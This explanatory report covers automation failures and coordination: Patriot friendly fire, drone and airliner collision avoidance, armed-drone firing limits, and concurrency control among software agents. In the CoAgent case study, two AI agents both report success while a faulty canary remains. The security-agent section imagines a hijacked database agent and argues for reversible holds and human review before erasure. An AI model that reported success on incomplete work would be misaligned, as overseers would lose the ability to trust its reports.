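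*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) examines a task closer to Patriot's. Twenty-four people had to tell friends from enemies in a simulation, with and without an aid. The aid could recognise a friend with a working transponder, but otherwise returned "unknown", which could mean a friend whose equipment had failed. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants what it was. Those who knew adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately.

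What the aid displays also matters. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, asked 18 people to match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Some aids organised the information and others recommended a decision. When a fairly reliable aid made a mistake, people made worse choices if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information.

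These laboratory studies were small and put nobody in danger, but their results match what the Army saw in the field. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of improved Patriot software, friendly shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. The test crews had been poorly trained, so the result is weak evidence about the software itself. But it shows that more control doesn't help people much if they haven't learned how to use it.

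Long quiet periods make the job harder. The general who asked for Hawley's study described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A larger crew does not always prevent friendly fire either. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the cruiser *Gettysburg* shooting down a Navy jet in 2024.

The Army made changes after 2003. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for the battalion command centres and better classification software. Hawley says trainees now learn to question the computer's classification, although he thinks their training is still too short.

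According to Brookings, the Army also now requires crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, but they typically still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The rule offers no protection when the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as it did when it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Human approval is useful when the person has time, evidence independent of the machine's conclusion, and permission to refuse. When there are only seconds to decide, people have to make most of the judgements beforehand, when they set rules such as how narrow the target criteria are and where the system may fire automatically. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm human operators and that a highly automated system is the right choice in that case.

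### When a security agent may isolate another agent

A security agent faces the same decision when another agent behaves strangely. Suppose the database agent in the five-agent company starts sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address at two in the morning. An attacker may have hijacked it, or the data team may have moved the backups. The security agent's detector performs like the classifier in the earlier example, so the chance of a hijacking is 49 percent.

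If a hijacked agent would do $50,000 of damage and each possible response would prevent all of it, *H* is $50,000. *F* depends on the response.

| Response | Loss if the agent is innocent (*F*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hold its outgoing data for ten minutes | $200 | 0.4% |
| Cut it off from the network until morning | $5,000 | 9% |
| Erase its machine and everything on it | $200,000 | 80% |

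The security agent has enough evidence to hold the data or cut off the database agent, but not to erase the database agent's machine. Reversible steps should require less evidence because a mistake causes only a delay and the work of undoing it. If an irreversible step is a mistake, the full loss remains however quickly someone notices.

More than one response can pass its threshold, so the security agent should choose the one with the lowest expected loss. At a probability of 49 percent, the expected loss is $24,500 for doing nothing, $2,550 for cutting off the database agent, and about $100 for holding its data. The security agent should therefore hold the data first, which gives it ten minutes to ask the data team about the new address.

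If the data team confirms the change, the security agent releases the data. If nobody answers, the chance of a hijacking is still about 49 percent, so the security agent should cut off the database agent until morning. It should not treat a sleeping employee's silence as permission to erase the machine.

Once the database agent is off the network, erasing its machine prevents very little further damage. If the extra benefit is only $1,000, the threshold rises from 80 percent to 99.5 percent. *H* should therefore count only the additional loss that a response prevents compared with a milder one, which means erasing the machine will seldom be justified. Erasing it would also destroy the evidence of what happened. The company can leave that decision to a person, who has until morning to look at the logs as well as the detector's result.

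Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. Cutting off the database agent halfway through moving a table could leave the table unusable, and reconnecting the agent would not repair it. The security agent should check which jobs are running and use the higher value of *F* if an interruption would do lasting damage.

Two protective agents can also clash as the F-16 and the Patriot battery did. If the database agent has its own defences, it might mistake the security agent's inspection for an intrusion and block it. The security agent would then have more evidence that the database agent had been hijacked. To prevent this, the company can require both agents to check credentials first and to refer any dispute to a person instead of acting further against each other.

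The company also needs a limit on how many agents the security agent can cut off at once. The officers who saw 15 missiles on their screen had good reason to suspect that the screen was wrong. Similarly, if the security agent suddenly reports four hijacked agents, a faulty update to its detector may be more likely than four break-ins. After the second isolation in an hour, the company could limit the security agent to short holds until a person has checked the detector.

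## Keeping drones and robots in a swarm from colliding or firing on each other

Drones that recognise each other as friends can still collide. If two drones are 200 metres apart and each flies straight at the other at 10 metres a second, the gap closes at 20 metres a second and they meet in 10 seconds. If a delayed radio message makes both drones react half a second late, the gap shrinks by another 10 metres before they start to turn. That delay uses up a twentieth of the time they have left when they are 200 metres apart, and half of it when they are 20 metres apart.

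Two drones can still collide even if both are programmed to get out of the way. If one is flying east and the other west, and each turns slightly north to avoid the other, they both drift north and are still head-on.

Two drones trying to avoid each other can also overcorrect. If they dodge to opposite sides and each moves far enough to prevent the collision alone, they open twice the gap they need. At the next calculation, each drone calculates that the other's dodge is enough, so both return to their original course and are again about to collide. They can repeat this until they no longer have time to avoid each other. Fixed-wing drones can't stop in midair to break the cycle.

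### Sharing the dodge equally

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed at the University of North Carolina, has each robot make half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision. Each robot measures its neighbours' positions and velocities and calculates its own change on the assumption that they follow the same rule, so the robots don't need to negotiate.

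For the two drones, suppose the safe distance between their centres is 10 metres. From A's point of view, B might as well be standing still while A approaches it at 20 metres a second. Draw a circle with a radius of 10 metres around B, and then draw the two lines from A that just touch the circle. The lines form a narrow cone, and A will pass too close if its velocity relative to B points anywhere inside it. The angle *θ* between the middle of the cone and either edge is given by

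sin *θ* = 10 / 200 = 0.05

which makes *θ* about 2.9 degrees. ORCA ignores collisions further off than some chosen time, say 20 seconds, but this one is only 10 seconds away.

The drones' relative velocity currently runs along the middle of the cone. The smallest change that moves it out is at right angles to the cone's edge:

*u* = 20 × sin *θ* = 20 × 0.05 = 1 metre a second

The drones each make half of that change, 0.5 metres a second, in opposite directions. Nearly all of it is sideways, so forward speed drops only from 10 to 9.975 metres a second. Ten seconds later each drone is 5 metres off its original line, so they pass 10 metres apart.

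The necessary change grows quickly as the drones get closer.

| Distance when the drones react | Time left | Change for each drone | Change if they react half a second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 10 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.53 m/s |
| 100 m | 5 s | 1 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 2 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 20 m | 1 s | 5 m/s | Too late, because they are already 10 m apart |

Even the 5 metres a second in the last row is optimistic, because a drone accelerating at 5 metres per second squared would need all the remaining time just to reach that speed.

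Halving the change also stops the swinging. Once each drone has made its half, the two will pass at exactly the safe distance, so neither can straighten out without re-entering the cone. In practice, a line separates the velocities A's rule allows from those it forbids. When B is 200 metres away, A must move at least 5 centimetres sideways for every metre it moves forward.

With ten neighbours there are ten such lines, and the drone picks the allowed velocity closest to the one it wanted. This takes little computing because the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of neighbours. But in a dense crowd there may be no velocity that satisfies every line. The drone then chooses the one that comes closest to satisfying them all, and may collide.

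The rule is proven to prevent collisions within the chosen time, provided such a velocity exists for each robot. The proof also assumes that all the robots follow the rule, know each other's positions and velocities exactly, and can change velocity instantly. No real drone meets the last two conditions. The owner can allow for errors in position by raising the safe distance, but only if the errors have a known limit. If each drone's position might be wrong by up to 2 metres, the safe distance rises from 10 metres to 14, which raises each drone's share from 0.5 to 0.7 metres a second.

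Measurement errors can also bring back the problem of dodging to the same side. In an exact head-on approach, both sides are equally good, so the drones need a convention such as always turning right. If they are slightly offset, each turns towards the nearer edge of the cone. But if the true offset is 20 centimetres and their measurements are off by a metre, A might turn left while B turns right, which takes both of them north.

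ORCA doesn't prevent deadlock either. If two ground robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, they will stop without colliding, but neither will reach its destination.

### Opposite instructions for airliners

Airliners use a system in which the aircraft do exchange messages. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) questions the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to the closest approach, mainly by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Above 20,000 feet it warns the pilots about 48 seconds ahead and gives an instruction about 35 seconds ahead. It only ever directs pilots to change or hold their vertical speed, usually by climbing or descending. The two computers coordinate as follows:

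1. The computer that detects the danger first works out whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical distance, and chooses one.
2. It sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction.
3. The other computer selects that opposite direction and sends its own choice back.
4. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

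Each address is a fixed number that no other aircraft has, so the tie-break always gives the same result in both cockpits. If drones A and B used this method, A could climb at 1 metre a second while B descended at the same speed, and they would be 10 metres apart vertically after 5 seconds. But if the radio link failed, each drone would choose a direction using only its own measurements, and both might climb.

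TCAS suits traffic sparser than a swarm. According to FAA slides, it processes at most 30 aircraft per one-second cycle. Its safety case also relies more on testing than on a proof like ORCA's. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes simulated stress tests it ran with the FAA's technical centre to find the limits of the logic.

### The Überlingen collision of 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had working collision-avoidance systems (TCAS), which correctly instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

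| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster. |
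| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear them because another aircraft is calling. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, both still descending. |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. This was a reasonable reading of the rules he had. The aircraft's operations manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide also described the system as a backup to air traffic control, and international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

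The controller couldn't have known when he spoke that his instruction conflicted with TCAS, because no automatic link sent TCAS instructions to the ground. He was also working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger tried eleven times to reach him. When he gave the Tupolev's crew the other aircraft's position, he put it on the wrong side.

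The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The TCAS instructions would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both descended.

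Near the end, TCAS also made matters slightly worse by instructing the Boeing to descend faster, which reduced the height difference between the two aircraft. This could happen because the computers coordinate the direction of a manoeuvre but not later increases in its rate. The version on board could reverse an instruction when a crew did the opposite, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had added such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced pilots' trust in the system. Because both aircraft were descending close together, the conditions for a reversal were never met.

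According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, European observers had noticed weaknesses in the reversal logic when one aircraft ignored its instruction, and engineers proposed a change in 2004. Version 7.1 later added logic for two aircraft that chase each other up or down. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has since introduced standards for a newer system, ACAS X, that works alongside version 7.1 and should reduce unnecessary alerts and reversals.

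Deciding who has final authority takes a fixed rule, not just better logic. Under American guidance, pilots now follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions, and controllers must not contradict a manoeuvre that a crew has reported. A drone fleet's last-second avoidance system likewise needs to take precedence over its central planner. The drones can also report each avoidance manoeuvre to the planner automatically, whereas airliners in 2002 relied on someone hearing a radio call.

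### Planning every path centrally

A central planner can prevent many of these encounters by choosing all the robots' paths together. Operators who reserve airspace before a flight do this in large blocks, but warehouse robots need a plan that sets which cell of the floor each one occupies at every second. Conflict-based search produces such a plan by first planning each robot's path separately. When two paths clash, it explores two alternatives, one in which the first robot avoids the clash and one in which the second does.

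For example, two robots might need to travel in opposite directions through a corridor one robot wide and three cells long, with the cells numbered 1 to 3 from west to east. Robot A is waiting just outside the west end and robot B just outside the east end, and there is room for them to pass each other outside the corridor. Each robot moves one cell per second. Alone, A would reach cells 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three seconds, and would leave the corridor after four. B would do the same in reverse, so the two journeys would take 8 seconds in total.

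Robots A and B would both be in cell 2 at second 2. The search therefore makes two copies of the joint plan, one that bars A from that cell at that second and one that bars B, and recalculates the barred robot's path in each. If A gives way every time, the search goes like this.

| New restriction on A | A's shortest remaining plan | Next clash |
|---|---|---|
| Not in cell 2 at second 2 | Leaves after 5 seconds | A and B try to swap cells 1 and 2. |
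| No move from cell 1 to cell 2 between seconds 2 and 3 | Leaves after 6 seconds | Both robots are in cell 1 at second 3. |
| Not in cell 1 at second 3 | Leaves after 7 seconds | None |

Robot A waits outside the corridor for three extra seconds while robot B comes through, and the total time is 11 seconds. The total is also 11 seconds if B gives way every time. The search also tries plans in which each robot gives way some of the time, but the robots still meet inside the corridor.

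The search always continues from the plan with the lowest total, so by the time it accepts a plan without clashes, no better one can exist. *Conflict-Based Search for Connected Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2020) explains why branching never rules out a workable plan. Two robots can't be in the same cell at once, so any workable plan must obey at least one of the two restrictions. *Resolving Head-On Conflicts for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Conflict-Based Search* (2020) also bases the guarantee on considering both ways to resolve each clash. A planner that always makes the less important robot wait would be faster, but it could miss the shortest plan.

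Trying both ways takes a lot of computation. The three-cell corridor takes up to 15 plans (1 at the start, then 2, 4 and 8). The number roughly doubles with each extra cell, so a corridor of 20 cells could take about two million plans even with only two robots.

A planner can reduce the computation by recognising the corridor and branching only once, on which robot goes through first. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) proves that such corridor restrictions still lead to the best plan. The planner can also accept a slightly worse plan. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) describes a family of methods that allow a controlled loss of quality. In this example, a planner with a tolerance of 10 percent could stop at any plan totalling up to 12.1 seconds. This is usually worthwhile in a busy warehouse, because a perfect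 plan is useless if it arrives after the robots have moved.

The search in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) is guaranteed to find the best plan if a solution exists. If two robots start inside a corridor with closed ends and have to swap places, no solution exists, and the basic search keeps adding waits to their plans forever. The search therefore needs a time limit, and someone has to decide what the robots do when time runs out.

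The plan also assumes that every robot keeps to its schedule. In the example, A enters cell 1 at the moment B leaves it, so if B's wheel slips for a second, the robots collide. The planner can avoid this by sending the robots the sequence in which to cross instead of a timetable. A would enter the corridor only after B reported leaving it. This makes A depend on B's message, and if B breaks down inside, A will wait until somebody makes a new plan.

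### Choosing between the methods

| | ORCA | TCAS | Conflict-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No collision for a set time, if a safe velocity exists and all robots obey | Opposite directions for two aircraft that exchange messages, but no guarantee that crews obey | No clashes and the best total time, if a solution exists and all robots keep to the plan |
| Computing cost | Low, and each robot does its own | Low, with at most 30 aircraft tracked | Can double with each extra conflict |
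| Communication | None, if sensors can measure neighbours' velocities | Direct link between the aircraft | Link from the planner to every robot |
| Deadlock | Possible | Outside its purpose | Ruled out by the plan, but possible if a robot breaks down |

The proofs for ORCA and conflict-based search hold only with perfect information. ORCA's proof assumes exact positions and velocities, while the proof for conflict-based search assumes an accurate map and robots that are where the plan puts them. With real sensors, the proofs still show that the rules themselves are sound, but the risk of collision depends on the size of the errors and the safety margin the owner allows.

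Central planning suits warehouse robots on a mapped floor because they can stop safely when something goes wrong. Drones in open air have more room but less time to react, so local avoidance matters more. A large fleet will probably need both, with the planner preventing most conflicts and the drones avoiding those it didn't foresee. The planner then has to hold back new instructions to a drone that is avoiding a collision until the drone is clear, as the controller at Überlingen should have been able to do with the aircraft there.

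### Evidence from drone shows and warehouses

The worst recent loss in a drone show happened in Melbourne in 2023, when an operator launched 500 drones over the harbour. The ATSB (2025), Australia's transport accident investigator, found that the wind exceeded the drones' published limit shortly after launch and reached more than twice the limit nearer the show area. The control computer lost contact with almost 400 drones, and 427 of the 500 ended up in the water. The computer displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm, and the pilot didn't know the wind speed was displayed.

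The wind triggered collisions as well as technical errors, according to ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*. It is not clear how many of the 427 lost drones hit another drone, so the 85 percent loss is not a collision rate. It does illustrate how a plan fails when the drones can't keep to it. A gust that pushes one drone 3 metres off course usually pushes its neighbours too. This does no harm if they all move together, but drones fighting a wind beyond their limit don't all move the same way.

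A show of about 1,000 drones in Sydney failed for a different reason on 25 May 2026. The operator, Skymagic, reported that 89 drones landed in the water, according to LBC (2026). Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) puts 83 in the water and six on a boardwalk. Skymagic said the radio environment had changed unexpectedly after take-off, which made some drones' positions inaccurate and set off their emergency landing procedure. The reports don't mention drones hitting each other, and nobody was hurt.

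An emergency landing procedure that is safe for one drone can be dangerous in a formation of 89. If drones are stacked and one of the upper ones can no longer determine its position and descends, it may land on those below. The operator can give each drone its own column of air for landing or have the lowest drones land first. Either method has to work without accurate position data, because losing that data is what triggers the landing.

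Research trials are much smaller. In *Affine formation maneuver control for gate-traversing drone swarms*, Huang (2026) flew seven small quadcopters in formation through gates of different heights and angles. All seven got through, which is good evidence that the method works on real machines. But seven drones form only 21 pairs, compared with about 500,000 in a show with 1,000 drones, so the result provides almost no evidence about how often drones in a large swarm would collide.

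Warehouse fleets should be the best source of evidence, because they run all day under central control. In July 2021, three robots collided on top of the storage grid at an Ocado grocery warehouse in south-east London and started a fire. The accident confirms that centrally controlled robots do collide and that a small collision can do a lot of damage, but one accident doesn't show how often collisions happen. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and that a new AI model would make its fleet travel 10 percent more efficiently. To help others assess safety, Amazon could also publish the number of collisions and deadlocks per million robot-hours.

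### Jamming one's own drones

Interference like the kind that disrupted the Sydney show is routine in the war in Ukraine, and some of it comes from the drones' own side. A jammer drowns out a drone's radio link or satellite positioning signal with noise. It affects every receiver on that frequency, so a jammer protecting one trench can bring down a friendly drone from the next trench.

A friendly jammer can be much stronger at the drone than the pilot's control signal, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot controls a drone with a 1-watt transmitter 5 kilometres away, and a friendly vehicle 1 kilometre from the drone switches on a 10-watt jammer. Ignoring antennas and terrain, the jammer's signal at the drone is 10 × 5² = 250 times as strong as the pilot's.

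Estimates of drone losses in Ukraine seldom separate friendly jamming from Russian jamming, and no reliable public figure exists for the friendly share. The pilot often knows only that the video feed has cut out. If jammers logged when and on which frequencies they transmitted, analysts could later match losses to causes.

Units reduce the problem by telling their neighbours which frequencies they will use and when, and by switching off jammers while friendly drones pass. A pause in jamming also lets enemy drones through, so it must be short, and the jammer's crew must know when the last friendly drone has passed. Jamming only the enemy's frequencies is better when the two sides use different ones, but they often use the same ones because both buy similar parts. Some drones now trail a thin optical fibre instead of using a radio link. Nobody can jam the fibre, but it can snag or break, and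 the fibres of several drones flying through the same trees could tangle.

When radio is jammed, drones that see each other with cameras can still use ORCA. But giving two drones opposite instructions requires a working link between them, and a central planner can't send corrections to robots it can't reach. Losing satellite positioning is worse, because the whole swarm may lose it at once. A safety margin sized for one drone's ordinary position error is too small when a hundred drones drift in different directions. The swarm therefore needs another way to measure the distances between drones, such as cameras or short-range radio, and a rule to spread out while their positions are uncertain.

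### Forbidden firing directions

An armed drone needs the positions of friendly drones before it can fire safely. Some Second World War bombers had gun turrets with a cut-out that stopped the guns whenever they pointed at the aircraft's own tail. The cut-out could be simple because the tail was always in the same place relative to the turret. Friendly drones move, so an armed drone has to keep updating the directions in which it must not fire.

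The size of each forbidden sector depends on how old the friend's last reported position is. Suppose a friendly drone is 100 metres away and can fly at 10 metres a second, and the owner wants a margin of 5 metres. If the report is *t* seconds old, the drone could be within *r* = 5 + 10*t* metres of the reported point. The angle to avoid on each side of that point is arcsin(*r* / 100).

| Age of the report | Radius to avoid | Width of the forbidden sector |
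|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 10 m | 11.5° |
| 2 seconds | 25 m | 29° |

With fresh position reports, 20 friendly drones around the shooter at that distance would block at most 230 of the 360 degrees. With reports two seconds old, 13 evenly spaced drones could block the whole circle, so the shooter could never fire. Faster position reports therefore help an armed swarm as much as better guns would. Another option is to shrink the margin and accept more risk to the friendly drones, which may be sensible if they are cheap and carry no people.

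The forbidden sector must also extend beyond the target, because a bullet that misses an enemy 50 metres away is still dangerous to a friend 100 metres away. The drone should check the sector again just before each burst, because a friend may fly into it while the gun is turning.

### Weapons that home on their own side

A homing weapon can turn towards a friendly unit after launch, so a clear line of fire isn't enough to protect friendly units. Navies faced this problem in 1943 with torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. The torpedoes couldn't distinguish friendly propellers from enemy ones, and the nearest propeller often belonged to the submarine that had fired.

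The German navy's T5 torpedo ran about 400 metres from the submarine before it armed. The crew also had orders to dive deep or keep silent after firing. The American Mark 24, which aircraft dropped on submerged submarines, had a depth limit so that it would not attack surface ships. The limit did not protect friendly submarines, so commanders had to keep them out of the area.

Some accounts blame the T5 for the disappearance of one or two German submarines in the winter of 1943–44. Nobody survived to confirm this, and enemy attacks or accidents could explain the losses just as well. The best-documented case of a submarine sinking itself involved a torpedo with no homing device. The American submarine *Tang* fired it in October 1944, but its steering failed and it circled back and hit the *Tang*, killing 78 of the 87 men on board.

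The torpedo that sank the *Tang* wasn't following a sound, so safeguards against homing would not have saved the submarine, but a device that disarmed any torpedo after it had turned too far might have. Drones that chase other drones by their heat or radar reflection need protection against both homing on friends and circling back. Keeping the seeker off until the drone has flown a minimum distance protects the launcher, and a height limit protects friendly aircraft flying in another layer. If the drone leaves its permitted area or turns back towards the launcher, it should disarm itself without waiting for a command, since the radio link may be jammed.

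## Sharing data, machines and budgets

When software agents share data, machines or a budget, the result can be wrong even if each agent does its own task correctly. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an example on a live test cluster, a group of services managed together. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on three services, including one called geo. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that later takes a small share of customer traffic. It was told to give the canary the same version as geo.

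| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services. | A finds three with the wrong version. |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads geo's version. | It is still the faulty one. |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary. | The canary has the faulty version and isn't on A's list. |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs the three services. | Geo is correct, but its canary isn't. |

Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the canary, but A treated it as outside the incident. The canary had no traffic yet, so it triggered no alarm, and the fault would have reached customers at the next release.

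Running the agents one after the other would have prevented this. If A goes first, geo is correct by the time B copies it. If B goes first, the faulty canary already exists when A makes its list, so A repairs four services instead of three. Neither order leaves the canary with the wrong version, so the result that occurred was not serializable.

The trouble came from what the agents read. B copied a service that A was about to change, and A relied on a list that B was about to make incomplete. Dividing up write access wouldn't have helped, because A changed only existing services while B created a new one. Separate working copies wouldn't help either, since nobody can copy a running cluster and merge the copies afterwards.

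### How often agents overwrite or outdate each other's work

A simpler fault is the lost update, in which one agent's save erases another's. In *S-Bus* (2026), Sajjad Khan had four agents write to one shared entry with no protection, and they silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. In a later paper, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

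Stale reads are harder to notice when they lead to actions outside the system. In Khan's hypothetical example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the traveller changes the date to the 21st through another agent, and the first agent books the flight for the 14th.

It isn't clear how common such cases are. Lyu and colleagues cite an audit of more than 200 runs that attributed over a third of failures to misalignment between agents. Khan, apparently discussing the same audit, says it mostly covers other problems, such as agents repeating steps. In his own tests, agents acted on stale information in 1, 35 or 100 percent of sessions depending on the task, but he had designed the 1 and 100 percent tasks to give those results. He considers finding real cases in deployed systems an open research question. An owner who wants to know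 the rate will have to log what each agent read and when.

### Locks and optimistic concurrency control

Two-phase locking is the strictest common form of locking. An agent takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it changes, and keeps its locks until it finishes its task. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same object, but an agent can get an exclusive lock only if no other agent holds any lock on that object.

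Lyu and colleagues reran the canary case with these locks. Both agents began by reading widely. B then couldn't create the canary because A had a shared lock on the whole list of services, and A couldn't repair geo because B had a shared lock on geo. After about 16 seconds they were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The software cancelled B's work and let A finish, and B started over.

With optimistic concurrency control, neither agent had to wait. A finished first, and its repairs made B's initial survey of the cluster out of date, so the software threw away about 32 seconds of B's work. Most of that work was still good, but B couldn't tell from the rejection which part was wrong.

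| Method | Time | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes |

Both classical methods come from databases, where a transaction usually takes milliseconds, but an agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model works. The software company Cursor had this problem with its coding agents. When the drone traffic index rejects a plan, the supplier only has to file another, but an agent whose change is rejected may lose its work on the whole task.

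Optimistic concurrency control also normally keeps changes private until the final check. B can't do that on a live cluster, because it has to create the canary before testing it.

### CoAgent's method

CoAgent lets the agents work at the same time and repairs conflicts afterwards. It relies on a language model's ability to identify which parts of its own work a change affects, which an ordinary database transaction can't do.

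At launch, the software gives each agent a fixed place in an order, for example A first and B second. The final result must match what the agents would have produced by working one at a time in that order. When an agent reads data, the software hides changes made by agents later in the order.

**Notices.** If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, the software sends the later agent a notice with the new value. In the canary case, B received a notice that geo's version had changed. B worked out that only the canary's version was affected and corrected it with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. If B had been first in the order, the notice would have gone to A, which would have added the canary to its repairs.

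Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because the agents might never finish if notices went both ways. For example, say *x* and *y* both start at 8, and one agent has to set *x* to half of *y* while the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. Working at the same time, they set both to 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, they set both to 2, then to 1, and so on. With one-way notices, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and is done. The second is notified that *x* is now 4, changes *y* to 2, and stops, which gives the same result as running the agents in order.

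**Registered undo steps.** Changes take effect immediately, so they can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a budget is $100, and the first agent has to add $10 before the second doubles the total to $220. If the second agent acts first, the result is $210. CoAgent avoids this by undoing the doubling, adding the $10 and doubling again. If the second agent had instead set the budget to $300, CoAgent would have nothing to undo and would record the $10 addition without applying it.

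A tool must prepare its undo step before it makes a change. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy. Some actions, such as payments and emails to outsiders, cannot be undone. CoAgent delays these until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

### The ten-workload comparison

Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half repairs to a live cluster, with ten trials of each pair. Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials gave a correct result.

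| Method | Speed compared with one after the other | Interruptions per trial | Token cost compared with one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | None | About the same |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks | Substantially higher |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0.93 times | 0.95 aborted attempts | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | No deadlocks | 1.15 times |

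Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine what it costs to run. CoAgent produced correct results about 5 percent less often than agents working one after the other. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent wrongly decided that a notice it had received didn't matter.

Uncoordinated agents succeeded 13 percent of the time on tasks designed to conflict, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they succeed in general. The original tasks never conflicted, so the researchers paired each one with a new task that would conflict with it. All the trials used two agents and the same inexpensive model. The comparison is good evidence of what the methods cost when conflicts are certain, but a company whose agents rarely use the same resources would see much smaller differences.

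Khan's measurements support this. In his tests, the only measurable overhead from a form of optimistic control was about 8 percent more tokens on one workload. Locking raised token use to as much as 1.6 times the uncoordinated level with one model and 2.3 times with another. The two papers' results probably differ partly because a rejection discards a single step in Khan's system but the whole task in the CoAgent comparison.

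Frequent conflicts also mean more retries. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, an agent needs 1 / (1 − *p*) attempts on average, or about 1.1 when one in ten fails and 2 when half do. Optimistic control therefore suits short steps and rare conflicts, while locks suit objects that agents constantly compete for but need only briefly.

### What CoAgent assumes

The proof that CoAgent gives a serializable result rests on three assumptions. Each agent must succeed when the agents run one at a time, in any order. Each must act only through registered tools that declare what they read and change, and must deal with a notice before doing anything else. An agent that gets a notice must also correctly identify and repair the affected work, which didn't always happen in the ten-workload comparison.

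Registering the tools may be the hardest part in practice. Agents often work through a command line, where one command can read or change almost anything. An engineer who edits the cluster by hand bypasses the system, so no agent gets a notice. *S-Bus* uses agents' network traffic to work out what they have read, but according to Lyu and colleagues, it missed 74 percent of reads in one coding test.

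CoAgent addresses this with a second agent that inspects the system without changing it and builds tools on request. In a separate test of 71 repair tasks, the second agent built 25 tools. The agent using them solved 63 tasks, against 45 for an agent with a plain command line, and took a fifth less time. This shows that the tools are practical to build and useful to a single agent, but the test didn't measure whether their declarations were complete enough to catch every conflict.

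### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Conventional automation has the same problem with stale reads. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon Web Services' report on its outage of 19–20 October 2025, describes how two copies of one program together erased the address of a major service.

The service was DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, publish the plans independently, so that a failure of one doesn't stop the updates. The outage began like this:

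1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the published one, which was true at the time. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly published the latest.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just published.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and published its old plan over the new one.
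5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the service in that region disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours, but related failures continued until the following afternoon.

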